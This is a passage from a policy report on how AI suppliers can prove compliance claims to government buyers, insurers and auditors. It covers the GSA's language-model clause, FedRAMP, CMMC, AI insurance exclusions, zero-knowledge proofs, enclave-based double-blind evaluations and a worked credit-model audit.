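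The clause applies when the government buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data will go into or come out of the model. It generally doesn't apply when a contractor uses a chatbot for its own office work. The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) sets out the deadlines for notifying the government. A contractor must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model. If the model's provider announces that it will withdraw the model, the contractor has five business days to tell the government. It has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, or a security incident affecting government data, and must then send daily updates until it has resolved the incident. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* adds a seven-day limit for reporting changes that materially increase bias,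 weaken safety guardrails or make answers less truthful.

These notices are signed statements, and many depend on information the contractor may not have. Often one company develops a model, another hosts it and a third builds it into the product the agency buys. The third company signs the contract and is responsible for the others' work. If the developer changed the model without announcing it, the contractor might learn of it from a customer's complaint. As with EU certificates, a commitment and attestations would reveal the change immediately. So the contractor has a reason to want verifiable claims from its own suppliers, even if the agency never asks for them.

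But the clause weakens that reason. A contractor must make its "best efforts" to vet subcontractors, and can show compliance by passing the terms on to them, keeping records of its checks and collecting "subcontractor attestations". Here an attestation is a statement signed by a person at the subcontractor, not a message signed by a chip. The Legal 500 notes that existing audit reports and certificates also count. A contractor with these papers on file has met its duty at little cost, even if one of them turns out to be wrong.

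The clause comes closest to requiring technical evidence in its rule on logs. A system that reasons in several steps, looks up documents or acts as an agent must give the government a summary of the steps it records. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the agency must be able to get this summary, along with an administrative audit trail, through a documented software interface. The requirement doesn't extend to explaining the model's internal reasoning. Published summaries of the clause don't mention signatures or commitments that would reveal later edits, but an agency could get much of the same protection by saving its own copy of the audit trail every day.

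Some other promises are much harder to check. At the end of a contract, the contractor must delete government data and anything made from it, including backups and fine-tuned weights, and document the deletion. Documentation can't prove that no other copy exists. If the data had only ever been readable inside a trusted execution environment, destroying the key would be enough, but the agency would still need evidence that the contractor had done so. Contractors must also disclose whether anybody has modified the model at a foreign government's request. An attestation of the software running today can't verify that disclosure, because it concerns the model's history.

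The government also reserves the right to run its own automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choosing, and to suspend the model at any time. Testing through the ordinary interface costs little and needs nothing from the supplier except access. It can show how a model behaves, but not what data went into it or how much compute its training took.

GSA's earlier drafts were broader. The March 2026 version required contractors to use only American AI systems and to supply, on request, documentation in line with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk management framework, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause For Schedule Contracts* (2026). Companies objected to its breadth. The June draft dropped the ban on foreign components but set separate obligations for developers, operators, integrators and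 service providers. Nvidia argued that obligations should depend on who handles the data, regardless of who built the model, and the final clause takes this approach. Its terms pass only to subcontractors that handle government data, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). A developer whose model is hosted by another company may therefore have no obligations under the clause, even though it knows most about how the model was made.

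The final clause also reduces what a supplier can lose. If the government terminates for cause, the contractor is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25 per cent of the order, which is $500,000 on a $2 million order. A supplier would not spend $600,000 on evidence just to avoid that cost, though it would also consider future contracts.

### Certificates that suppliers already buy

Federal suppliers pay large sums for evidence when they can't sell without it. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for government use after an outside assessment of their security. Consultants commonly estimate that the traditional route costs several hundred thousand to a few million dollars and takes a year or more. The GSA clause makes this approval more valuable. It generally limits government data to agreed premises or FedRAMP-authorised services,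 unless the contracting officer consents in writing to an exception. It also lets suppliers reuse an authorised system's FedRAMP incident reports to meet the clause's notice requirement.

The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) shows how a buyer can move from signed statements to outside checks. From the end of 2017, defence contractors that handled sensitive unclassified information had to implement 110 security requirements from a NIST standard, but the department mostly relied on their own statements that they had done so. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors weren't implementing the requirements consistently. The department announced CMMC the same year, rewrote it in 2021 and began to put it in contracts in November 2025. Its schedule allowed a year of mainly self-assessment before many contractors would need a certificate from an accredited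 assessor. The department estimated that a small company would pay about $105,000 over a three-year cycle for the assessment and related paperwork, excluding the security measures themselves, which the company should already have had in place.

CMMC took almost nine years to go from a promise to a compulsory certificate, even with a large buyer, a written standard and clear evidence that suppliers were falling short. Standards for AI are less settled, and nobody has yet measured how often AI suppliers' statements are wrong. But small manufacturers began to budget for the CMMC certificate once the department made it a condition of sale, even though it brought them no new customers outside defence.

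In section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, Congress ordered the department to develop a security framework for AI that covers risks such as tampering, theft and insider threats. The framework is to extend existing schemes such as CMMC, and the department must write it into its procurement rules. Assessors would probably check access controls, staff vetting and the handling of model weights. A company can prove some of this with hardware. Attested machines that release the weights only to approved software would be good evidence that the weights are protected from theft, and an assessor might accept them in place of written procedures.

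Both schemes produce an expert's opinion at a point in time. FedRAMP has begun to change this with a redesign, FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written material with automated checks that a provider can repeat while the service is running. The evidence still comes from the provider's own systems, so a dishonest provider could falsify it. But buyers who get used to machine-readable evidence will find it easier to accept an attestation later.

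### Europe and Britain

In March 2025, an EU network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model contract clauses for AI, with one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The high-risk version commits the supplier to the AI Act's main duties, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging and human oversight, and lets the buyer audit the supplier. The clauses are voluntary, but the Act's own duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027, so a city that adopts the clauses now can hold suppliers to these duties before the law does. Suppliers provide the same evidence as under the Act, mostly their own records.

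The British government asks for less. Its Procurement Policy Note 017, in force since February 2025, gives departments optional questions for bidders, such as whether they used AI to write the bid and whether the service will use AI. Bidders answer in a questionnaire, and the department may follow up with its own checks.

### How an insurer could price evidence

An insurer sets a premium by estimating how often a customer will have a loss and how large it will be, then adding its costs and a margin. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of the companies that want AI cover are careful and have a 2 per cent chance each year of a $5 million loss, while the other half are careless and have an 8 per cent chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart must charge everybody at least $250,000 a year, the average expected loss. A careful company's expected loss is $100,000, so it would pay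 up to $150,000 a year for evidence that got it the lower price. Without such evidence, careful companies may drop out, leaving the insurer with the careless ones, who cost it an average of $400,000 each a year.

Insurance discounts are a better source of demand for evidence than most of the procurement rules, because the buyer of the evidence gains from it directly. They work only if the insurer has claims data showing that companies with the evidence have fewer losses, and if the evidence is hard for careless companies to imitate. If companies can get the discount by ticking a box, careless ones will tick it too.

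Insurers also care whether losses happen at the same time. If an insurer covers 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss in a given year, its average yearly cost is $10 million. If the losses are independent, it will hardly ever pay more than $25 million in a year. If all 1,000 customers use the same model and losses occur only when it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second case. Evidence that one customer supervises its chatbot well doesn't help much with this risk, because the fault lies in a model that the customer didn't make.

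### The exclusions

Verisk's ISO unit writes the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use. In January 2026 it issued three optional forms that remove generative AI from general liability policies, which companies rely on when a member of the public sues them. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of them:

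- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Advertising injury includes harms such as defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and leaves cover for physical harm in place.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the separate part of a policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

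American insurers generally file new wording with state regulators before they use it. *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026), an opinion piece in a trade journal, reports that more than 60 property and casualty groups had filed to adopt AI exclusions by November 2026. Not all of them had put the exclusions into policies. A filing gives an insurer the option to do so, and some have said they only want the option. *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article from AI Central, reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had no plans to use its exclusions immediately. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Jergler, expected that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until policies came up for renewal.

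Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. WR Berkley's would bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that merely contain it. Even the standard forms may exclude a wide range of losses, because an insurer relying on the words "arising out of" may not have to show that AI was the only cause, according to the National Law Review. In one case, staff at the engineering firm Arup approved a transfer that cost it £20 million after a video call with fake versions of their colleagues. AI Central counts this among cases with no human decision in the causal chain, even though people approved the payment. Insurers and customers can expect many disputes about AI's role in causing a loss.

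In October 2026 John Doyle, chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, objected that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that Doyle wanted a discussion of how AI changes companies' exposure and how the risks add up across customers, and noted that there had been very few claims. Doyle's colleague Nick Studer said that AI is often a new version of an old risk, and that insurers will find it impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Brokers earn their living by finding cover for clients, so they have a commercial reason to dislike exclusions. Studer's argument about causes doesn't depend on that motive, and the Arup case supports it.

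An insurance exclusion for AI removes most of the demand for evidence about AI systems, because an insurer that doesn't cover a chatbot has no reason to ask how the company tested it. The exclusion may create a little demand for a different kind of evidence, because a policyholder may need to show after a loss that AI wasn't involved. A dated, tamper-evident record that an employee wrote a disputed advertisement would then be worth money. This market would be small at best, and each record would cover one document rather than the AI model.

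### Why insurers excluded first

Insurers mainly fear a single failure that affects many customers. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but would struggle with a fault in a widely used model that produced thousands of claims at once, according to AI Central. Companies have concentrated their use on a few models, so insurers can't rely on the usual assumption that losses are independent. Attestations from further up the supply chain that identified the model behind each policyholder's product would at least let an insurer count, and limit, the customers that depended on the same model. The sources on AI insurance don't describe any insurer that asks for this.

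Insurers also lack the claims data to tell good evidence from bad. Doyle cited limited claims as an argument against exclusions, but having few claims also means an insurer can't know whether a company that runs adversarial tests on its chatbot loses less money than one that doesn't. The research firm Gartner has projected more than 2,000 AI-related legal claims worldwide by the end of 2026, according to a Mondaq article on AI insurance. Even that many would leave few claims in each group once an insurer had divided them by industry, type of harm and kind of evidence.

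Finally, an insurer can add a page of questions about AI to its application form for almost nothing, while it would need specialists to judge a test report, let alone a cryptographic proof. The customer's signature gives the insurer some protection, because a false answer may let it cancel the policy. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. After a ransomware attack, Travelers alleged that this protected only the firewall. Within weeks, the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The threat of cancellation encourages accurate answers from honest companies that read the form carefully, but the insurer discovers false answers from other companies only after they make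 a claim.

Cyber insurance is also the best reason to think this will change. Insurers began with vague policy wording and short questionnaires. After ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, they raised prices and began to require particular controls, such as multi-factor authentication, offline backups and software that detects intruders. Companies that had put off these measures for years adopted them to renew their cover. Some insurers now also scan customers' internet-facing systems, which gives them evidence that doesn't depend on the customer's word. Gartner expects insurers to take a similar approach to AI within the next decade, making cover conditional on demonstrable controls.

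The comparison with cyber insurance suggests that AI insurers will demand some evidence, but probably not soon. Cyber insurers changed their habits only after heavy losses, which AI insurers haven't had yet. Login controls are also easy to describe and work in much the same way at every company. Nobody has found a single AI measure that is as easy to describe and clearly reduces claims. Cyber insurers now ask more precise questions, but they still mostly accept the customer's signed answers.

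### The policies that cover AI

Insurers that do offer AI cover tend to want more evidence, though how much varies widely. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026. The policy covers, for example, water damage caused by a chatbot's faulty installation guide. Descriptions of the product focus on what it covers and mention no technical test. A small business that rents its chatbot from a large developer could do little testing anyway.

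Since 2018, Munich Re has had a separate business, aiSure, that guarantees the performance of AI systems. Its specialists examine how a company built and tested its model before they agree to cover it. Specialist firms in the Lloyd's market in London take a similar approach, combining an independent evaluation of the model with liability cover, according to the Mondaq article. One of them, Armilla, sells policies that can pay out when a model gets worse. In 2025 the Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers fell from 95 to 85 per cent. Such a policy needs a measured starting point, so insurer and customer must agree on the test, the score and the version of the model that earned it. A commitment to that version would cost very little and could prevent an expensive dispute.

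The AI Underwriting Company, a San Francisco startup that launched in July 2025, runs the most ambitious scheme. It publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, which covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An independent auditor checks the supplier's policies and controls, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. The certificate lasts a year, provided the testers repeat their work at least every three months. A certified supplier can then buy insurance based on the results. The insurer is meant to lose money if the standard is lax, which gives it a reason to keep the tests rigorous. How well this works depends on how much of the risk the scheme's designers bear, because they also earn money by issuing certificates.

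QBE, an Australian insurer, offers to cover fines under the EU AI Act if the policyholder can demonstrate compliance with the Act's governance framework. Under the Act, providers assess most high-risk systems in Annex III themselves, so a policyholder could presumably meet QBE's condition with documents it wrote itself.

| Buyer or insurer | What the supplier hands over | Whose word it rests on |
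|---|---|---|
| US agencies, December 2025 memorandum | Use policy, model cards with test scores, user guides, feedback channel | The developer's |
| GSA clause | Notices, signed statements from subcontractors, step summaries, audit trail | The contractor's, though the agency can test the model |
| FedRAMP | Assessment report and continuing security reports | An outside assessor's and the provider's |
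| CMMC, for many contractors | Certificate every three years | An accredited assessor's |
| EU model clauses, high-risk version | Technical documentation and logs | The supplier's, though the buyer can audit |
| UK procurement note | Answers to optional questions | The bidder's |
| Lloyd's specialists | Access for a model evaluation | An independent evaluator's |
| AIUC-1 | Audit evidence and access for tests every quarter | The auditor's and testers' |
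| QBE endorsement | Evidence of compliance with the AI Act | Often the policyholder's |

None of these buyers requires a proof that can be checked without trusting a person or a company. The insurers with the strictest tests come closest to needing one, because they have to know that the model they tested is the one in use. An attestation would confirm this between quarterly tests, when a customer is most likely to swap in a cheaper model.

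### Two proposals to governments

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed the AI Assurance Levels. It also suggested that governments could increase demand for audits of frontier developers, without a general audit law, by resolving insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage and by making these audits part of public procurement.

Until regulators decide on the requests to exclude AI, companies don't know what their next policy will cover, and insurers have little reason to invest in judging AI systems. If regulators refused the exclusions, insurers would have to carry the risk and would want evidence to price it. They might also raise prices for everybody or stop selling some policies, and losses that hit many customers at once could endanger a smaller insurer. If regulators allowed the exclusions, companies would know they had no cover and could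 go to specialist insurers, who do ask for tests. Either decision would probably create more demand for evidence than the current uncertainty, but refusal carries the greater risk. Regulators could instead let insurers exclude AI only for customers without an acceptable audit. That would give companies a direct reason to buy one, provided regulators said what counts as acceptable.

The procurement proposal needs fewer new decisions. The GSA clause already accepts audit material as evidence that a contractor has vetted its suppliers, so GSA could make an audit of the model's developer compulsory for certain purchases. It has shown with FedRAMP that it can make an outside assessment a practical condition of sale. But the clause's history suggests this would be hard. Between March and September, GSA narrowed its terms in response to industry and removed the duties that would have applied to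 developers as such. An agency that wants the best models can buy from only a handful of companies, and those companies know it. The Defense Department could insist on CMMC because it had tens of thousands of small suppliers who needed its business more than it needed any one of them.

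## Choosing a proof that answers a legal requirement

Before a company can offer a proof to an auditor, an agency or an insurer, someone has to rewrite the buyer's requirement as a statement that a computer can check. How well this works depends on the kind of claim the company must make.

A claim of quantity states a number, such as a test score or the number of operations used in training. To prove a test score, a developer first publishes commitments to the model, the questions and the scoring program. The developer then proves that running this program on this model and these questions gives a score of, for example, at least 85 per cent. A count of operations is as easy to state, but proving it establishes less. A developer can show that a declared run of 9 × 10^25 operations produced a model, but the proof doesn't cover other runs or undeclared compute.

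A claim of identity is a claim that two models are the same, usually the audited model and the one in service. It is the easiest claim to prove, because the verifier only has to compare two fingerprints. But changing one parameter changes the fingerprint completely, while legal requirements often depend on whether a change is significant. For example, the Digital Omnibus's exemption for older systems lasts until their design changes significantly. If the fingerprints differ, a person still has to decide whether the change was significant.

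A claim of origin is about the data that went into a model. A developer could prove that a dataset with a certain fingerprint produced the model, and that the dataset contains none of the files on a list. The proof would miss a copy of a listed file converted to another format, unless the two sides had agreed on a program for recognising near-copies. It also can't show that the developer had permission to use the files in the dataset.

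The last group covers claims about process or judgement, such as the claim that people adequately oversee a system or that its training data are representative. As with the AI Act's demand for "appropriate" traceability, somebody has to decide what the word requires before a developer can prove anything. A regulator could decide that data are representative if each age group's share is within two percentage points of its share in the census, and a developer could then prove that its data meet this test. But the regulator would have to choose the groups, the margin and the reference population, and a developer might pass with data that are poor in every other respect. Adequate human oversight is even harder to prove, because a log can show that an employee approved a decision four seconds after opening the file, but not whether she thought about it.

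| Legal duty | Sort of claim | What a computer could check | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer threshold | Quantity | A declared run produced the model in fewer than 10^26 operations | Which earlier or related training counts |
| Accuracy of a high-risk system | Quantity | The committed model reaches a given score on a committed test | Whether the test resembles real use and the score is good enough |
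| Notice of a changed model | Identity | The model in service has the approved fingerprint | Whether a change is significant |
| Copyright and training data | Origin | The committed dataset produced the model and contains no file on a list | What belongs on the list |
| Representative data | Judgement, partly replaceable by a quantity | Each group's share is within an agreed margin | The groups, the margin and the population |
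| Human oversight | Judgement | A named account approved each decision | Whether the review was adequate |

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers

A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that a particular model gave a particular answer, without disclosing the model. Suppose a lender's model multiplies an applicant's income by 3 and debts by −2, then adds the results to get a score. An applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 15, both in thousands, scores 120 − 30 = 90. The lender wants to prove that 90 is the correct score while keeping the weights, 3 and −2, secret.

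The lender first commits to the weights by publishing their fingerprint. Otherwise the proof would be worthless, because many other weights, such as 6 and −10, also give 90.

Next, the lender rewrites the model as an arithmetic circuit, a list of additions and multiplications. Here the circuit has two multiplications and one addition, plus the steps that check that the weights match their fingerprint. A neural network needs many more steps, and some of its operations, commonly replacing negative numbers with zero, are neither additions nor multiplications. For these, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table computed beforehand. The circuit works with whole numbers, so the prover also scales and rounds the model's fractions.

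The lender then runs the circuit and records every intermediate value. It has to show that it knows secret weights *w* such that *C(x, w) = y*, where *C* is the circuit, *x* is the applicant's data and *y* is the score. It encodes the record as a polynomial, commits to that polynomial, and reveals its value at a few randomly chosen points. This catches cheating because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the degree is about 2^20 (a million) and the points come from a set of about 2^254 numbers, a false record passes a single check with a probability of about 1 in 2^234. The lender derives the random points from a hash of what it has already committed to, so it doesn't have to exchange messages with each verifier.

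Finally, the verifier runs a short program on the proof, the fingerprint, the applicant's data and the score. The verifier can do this months later, without contacting the lender. To prove a model's score on a test instead of a single answer, the prover repeats the process for each question, or adds steps that count the correct answers and reveal only the total.

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built ZKMLOps, a system to organise this work for auditors. In their example, a financial institution has to convince an auditing company that its credit scores come from the approved model. Before anybody writes a circuit, the institution's engineers write a document recording the purpose of the audit, the stage of the model's life it covers, the proof system they chose and the weaknesses they accepted. An auditor can read this document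 without knowing cryptography.

They timed the proofs on an Apple desktop-class machine with 48 gigabytes of memory. The table gives their results with ezkl, an open-source tool for turning models into proofs.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one answer | Time to check it | Timed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on income data | 110 | 0.61 seconds | 0.16 seconds | 10 |
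| Small neural network, on credit data | 7,800 | 0.74 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 10 |
| Smallest image-recognition network | 415,000 | 7.9 seconds | Not given | 1 |
| Largest image-recognition network | 3.5 million | 7.8 seconds | Not given | 1 |

Without a proof, the small credit network runs in 6.7 microseconds. Proving its answer takes three-quarters of a second, about 110,000 times as long, but that is still acceptable for a loan decision.

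The image-recognition networks took almost the same time at every size. Scaramuzza and colleagues attribute this to ezkl's padding, which rounds the length of each circuit up to a power of two and gave all five networks circuits of the same length. These times need replication before anyone uses them to plan an audit, because each comes from a single run. It is also surprising that the largest network fits the same circuit size as the smallest, since it performs about 30 times as many multiplications per image.

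### The trouble with larger models

The rounding step causes more trouble as models grow. Large language models run on fast approximate arithmetic, while most proof systems prove a whole-number copy of the model. Song (2026) explains in *FlashProve-Next* that on long texts the copy and the original can produce different words. An honest company could then not prove an answer that its own model gave. A failed proof could also leak information about the hidden model, because the failure depends on the model's internal values.

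The other obstacle is computing time. Song describes FlashProve, a different system, as the most efficient of the complete proof systems he knows. He reports that its proving time per graphics processor is 71 to 93 times what a commercial-grade server needs to read the prompt. That is much less than the 110,000-fold slowdown for the small credit network, although the two figures compare different things. Few companies would accept that much extra computation for every answer.

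Song, an independent researcher, proposes checking only random samples of the computation. The company publishes a commitment to the model it uses, including its number formats and hidden instructions. It serves customers as usual while software records the intermediate values. The company then proves that a random selection of steps was correct to within normal rounding error. Because each step starts from the recorded values, errors don't accumulate, and the company doesn't need a whole-number copy of the model.

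If half of the computation is wrong, each random sample has a one in two chance of hitting a wrong step, so the chance that 105 samples all miss is 1 in 2^105. Song assumes that a dishonest company may make up to 2^64 attempts to get a selection that misses every wrong step, which gives it a chance of about 1 in 2^41. The design checks three separate groups of steps, so it needs 315 samples.

At these settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation on every answer and never be caught. Lowering this limit to 10 per cent takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song argues for the looser limit because common ways of cheating change most of the computation. For example, a company that secretly sends a customer's question to a smaller model gets nearly every step wrong.

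In November 2026, Song's prototype took about 450 seconds on a graphics processor to prove one answer from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using a faster mode with 153 samples and a weaker guarantee. The proof was 8 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in about 10 milliseconds. Song hasn't finished the formal argument that this mode keeps the model secret. He also ran a 4-billion-parameter model at a reduced development setting, and tested one type of check on a 30-billion-parameter model without hiding the weights involved. He published the results alone as a preprint, and nobody else appears to have reproduced them. Proofs for language models seem to be becoming possible, but the results don't show that a company could yet attach one to every answer from its largest model.

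### Running the test inside a protected chip

A trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, avoids the heavy mathematics. The chip runs the test at close to normal speed and signs a statement of what it ran. This suits safety tests, where the evaluator wants to hide the questions so that the developer can't train on them, and the developer wants to hide the model.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure in detail:

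1. One side rents a machine with an enclave. It can switch the machine off but gets no other privileges.
2. Each side asks the chip for an attestation. It checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the message is fresh, and that the fingerprints match the software it expects. The software is open source and gives an identical result whenever anyone builds it, so either side can work out the right fingerprints for itself.
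3. The developer sends the model, and the evaluator sends the questions, over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
4. Both sides approve the code. A side that needs to hide part of its code can do so, but the hidden part may only use functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the overall scores, and shuts down.

The parties can then publish the score with the signed record of what produced it. Everyone still relies on the chip maker for its keys and for low-level chip software that no outsider can rebuild.

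*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial across two organisations, which OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ran in 2024 on Nvidia's H100 chip. The trial used public stand-ins for secret material. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions replaced the institute's data. Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the files and run the test. People spent most of the time agreeing on the test, even with nothing secret at stake. Participants asked for something like the padlock icon in a web browser, so that they wouldn't have to read the technical details.

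In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind tests of a commercial model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare the problem these tests address to a student seeing the exam questions in advance. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own test of harmful content in the Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers.

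Trask and colleagues say that a user is safe as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude. In this pilot, Google both owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators were hiding their questions from the company that physically controlled the machines. Their protection depended on the chip makers and on their own checks of the software. That is probably enough for a commercial benchmark.

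### What a signed test costs

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost with a prototype at the University of Cambridge. The prototype tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which run on ordinary processors. The researchers compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each to fit it into the enclave's memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic content. They also ran the tests on the same type of processor without an enclave and on an Nvidia graphics processor for comparison.

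| | Enclave, compressed model | Same type of processor, no enclave | Graphics processor, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words or word fragments per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 words or fragments | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Going by the paper's own prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as a graphics processor. The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times, but that figure compares the graphics processor with an ordinary processor that has no enclave. The enclave costs 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor. Even so, a test that generates a million words or word fragments would cost only $58 in the enclave, against $1.20 on the graphics processor. Speed is more of a problem, since the same test would take more than six days instead of about 82 minutes.

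Most of this overhead should disappear on graphics processors that have their own enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a finished version would cost as little as five times the normal price. Trask and colleagues cite an earlier paper about the H100 that puts the extra computing on that chip at less than 5 per cent. Neither figure includes the time lawyers and engineers spend agreeing on the test.

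The drop in accuracy matters more for a legal claim. The compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower than the uncompressed one, though the two setups differed in more than compression. In the Cambridge design, the enclave itself compresses the model and signs a statement linking the compressed version to the original. A regulator can therefore check where the tested model came from, but the score is still for a weaker version than the one customers may use.

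The design also covers the model's use after the test. When a user asks a question, the model runs in a new enclave, which loads it only if its fingerprint matches the audit record. The user receives the answer with an attestation that links the model, its test result, the question and the answer. This directly supports an identity claim, because it shows the user that the audited model gave that reply.

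### Proof of training

Proof of training can support a claim about a model's origin or the number of operations used to train it. In the basic method, the developer commits before training to the dataset, the training program and the order in which the program will read the data. During training, it regularly saves copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, and sends the verifier a commitment to each one as it saves it. Afterwards, the verifier chooses some of the intervals between checkpoints at random. For each, it loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the training on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The developer can keep its secrets if the verifier does this inside an enclave.

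Suppose the log contains 1,000 intervals and the developer secretly used other data in 50 of them. If the verifier re-runs 60 intervals chosen at random, it has about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false one, using 6 per cent of the original computing. For a run of 10^26 operations, 6 per cent is 6 × 10^24 operations, more than half the amount above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. A regulator would need access to a large data centre to check one model.

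The method is much worse at detecting small amounts of undeclared data. If the developer used such data in only one interval, the same check would miss it 94 per cent of the time. The comparison also has to allow for small differences, because graphics processors don't always produce identical results, and a dishonest developer could hide changes within that allowance. Like any other log, this one omits runs the developer doesn't declare.

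With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier would not have to re-run the training. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) summarises an early test in which a team including Policharla proved the training of a logistic regression model on a 4-gigabyte dataset. The proof took about 4,000 times as much work as the training, so a model that trains in a minute would need almost three days to prove. The proof was less than a tenth the size of the training data, so it could have been as large as 400 megabytes. Better methods have appeared since, but an overhead anywhere near 4,000 times would rule out proofs for a frontier model.

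The team's approach can also show that a dataset has certain statistical properties, so it is useful for the replaceable part of a representativeness claim. A lender could prove that a quarter of its training records came from applicants under 30 without showing anyone the records.

### A lender's credit model

Suppose a European lender uses a neural network to assess 200,000 loan applications a year. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties begin in December 2027, the lender will have to document the system's accuracy. It declares that the model's predictions of whether customers will repay are correct in 76 per cent of cases. An auditor wants evidence, but the lender won't hand over the model, which it regards as a trade secret.

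The duty requires an appropriate level of accuracy. The lender and the auditor narrow this to a statement they can test, that the approved model correctly predicts the outcome of at least 760 of the 1,000 past loans in an agreed test set. The auditor should choose the loans, because a lender could pick easy cases or ones it had used to train the model.

The lender commits to the model, including its circuit and weights, and to the test set. For the test set, Scaramuzza and colleagues use a Merkle root, a single fingerprint of a whole list that lets the lender show later that any particular record was on it. The lender then proves each of the 1,000 answers. If its network is as small as the credit network in the ZKMLOps test, proving takes about 12 minutes on one machine, checking takes the auditor about two and a half minutes, and the proofs take up about 21 megabytes. The electricity costs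 almost nothing. Most of the cost would be paying specialists to build the circuit and paying for the auditor's time to learn to read the result.

The proof covers a rounded copy of the model, not the original. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, rounding can change an answer by up to about 0.1 per cent. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.6000, an applicant who scores 0.6003 on the original could score 0.5998 on the copy, and the proof would show a refusal where the lender had approved the loan. The two sides need to agree in advance on a rule for such cases.

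At this point the auditor knows that a model with a certain fingerprint passed the test, but not whether the lender uses that model to decide applications. A dishonest lender could keep the approved model for audits and run a harsher one on its customers, and every proof would still be valid. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap". They give the example of Volkswagen, which was found in 2015 to have programmed its cars to behave differently during emissions tests.

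Attested hardware would close much of the gap, as it would for an EU certificate. If the lender doesn't want to rely on a chip maker, it could keep a chained log instead. Each time the model scores an applicant, the lender adds a fingerprint of the input and the score to the log, and every evening it sends the auditor a commitment to the log. Later, the auditor picks 300 decisions at random, and the lender has to prove that the approved model gives the recorded score for each one. If the lender had used a different model that changed the score in 1 per cent of cases, the audit would have about a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. The 300 proofs would take less than four minutes.

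But the log has to record the real decisions. A lender could fill it with scores from the approved model and send customers different ones. To prevent this, each customer's letter could include the fingerprint of their log entry, so that the customer or a consumer group could check it against the log.

The lender could even prove all 200,000 decisions, which would take about 41 hours of computing a year. Sampling is simpler. The lowest rate Scaramuzza and colleagues tried was one proof per 1,000 answers, but they tested it on only 300 inputs, too few to expect even one proof. Multiplying the sampling rate by the proving time therefore gives a better estimate of the computing time needed than their measurements at that rate.

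Even with all this evidence, the regulator wouldn't know whether:

- applicants gave their true incomes, or the lender's staff typed them in correctly
- the 1,000 test loans resemble the people who apply now
- the model treats women or ethnic minorities unfairly through data that stand in for sex or race
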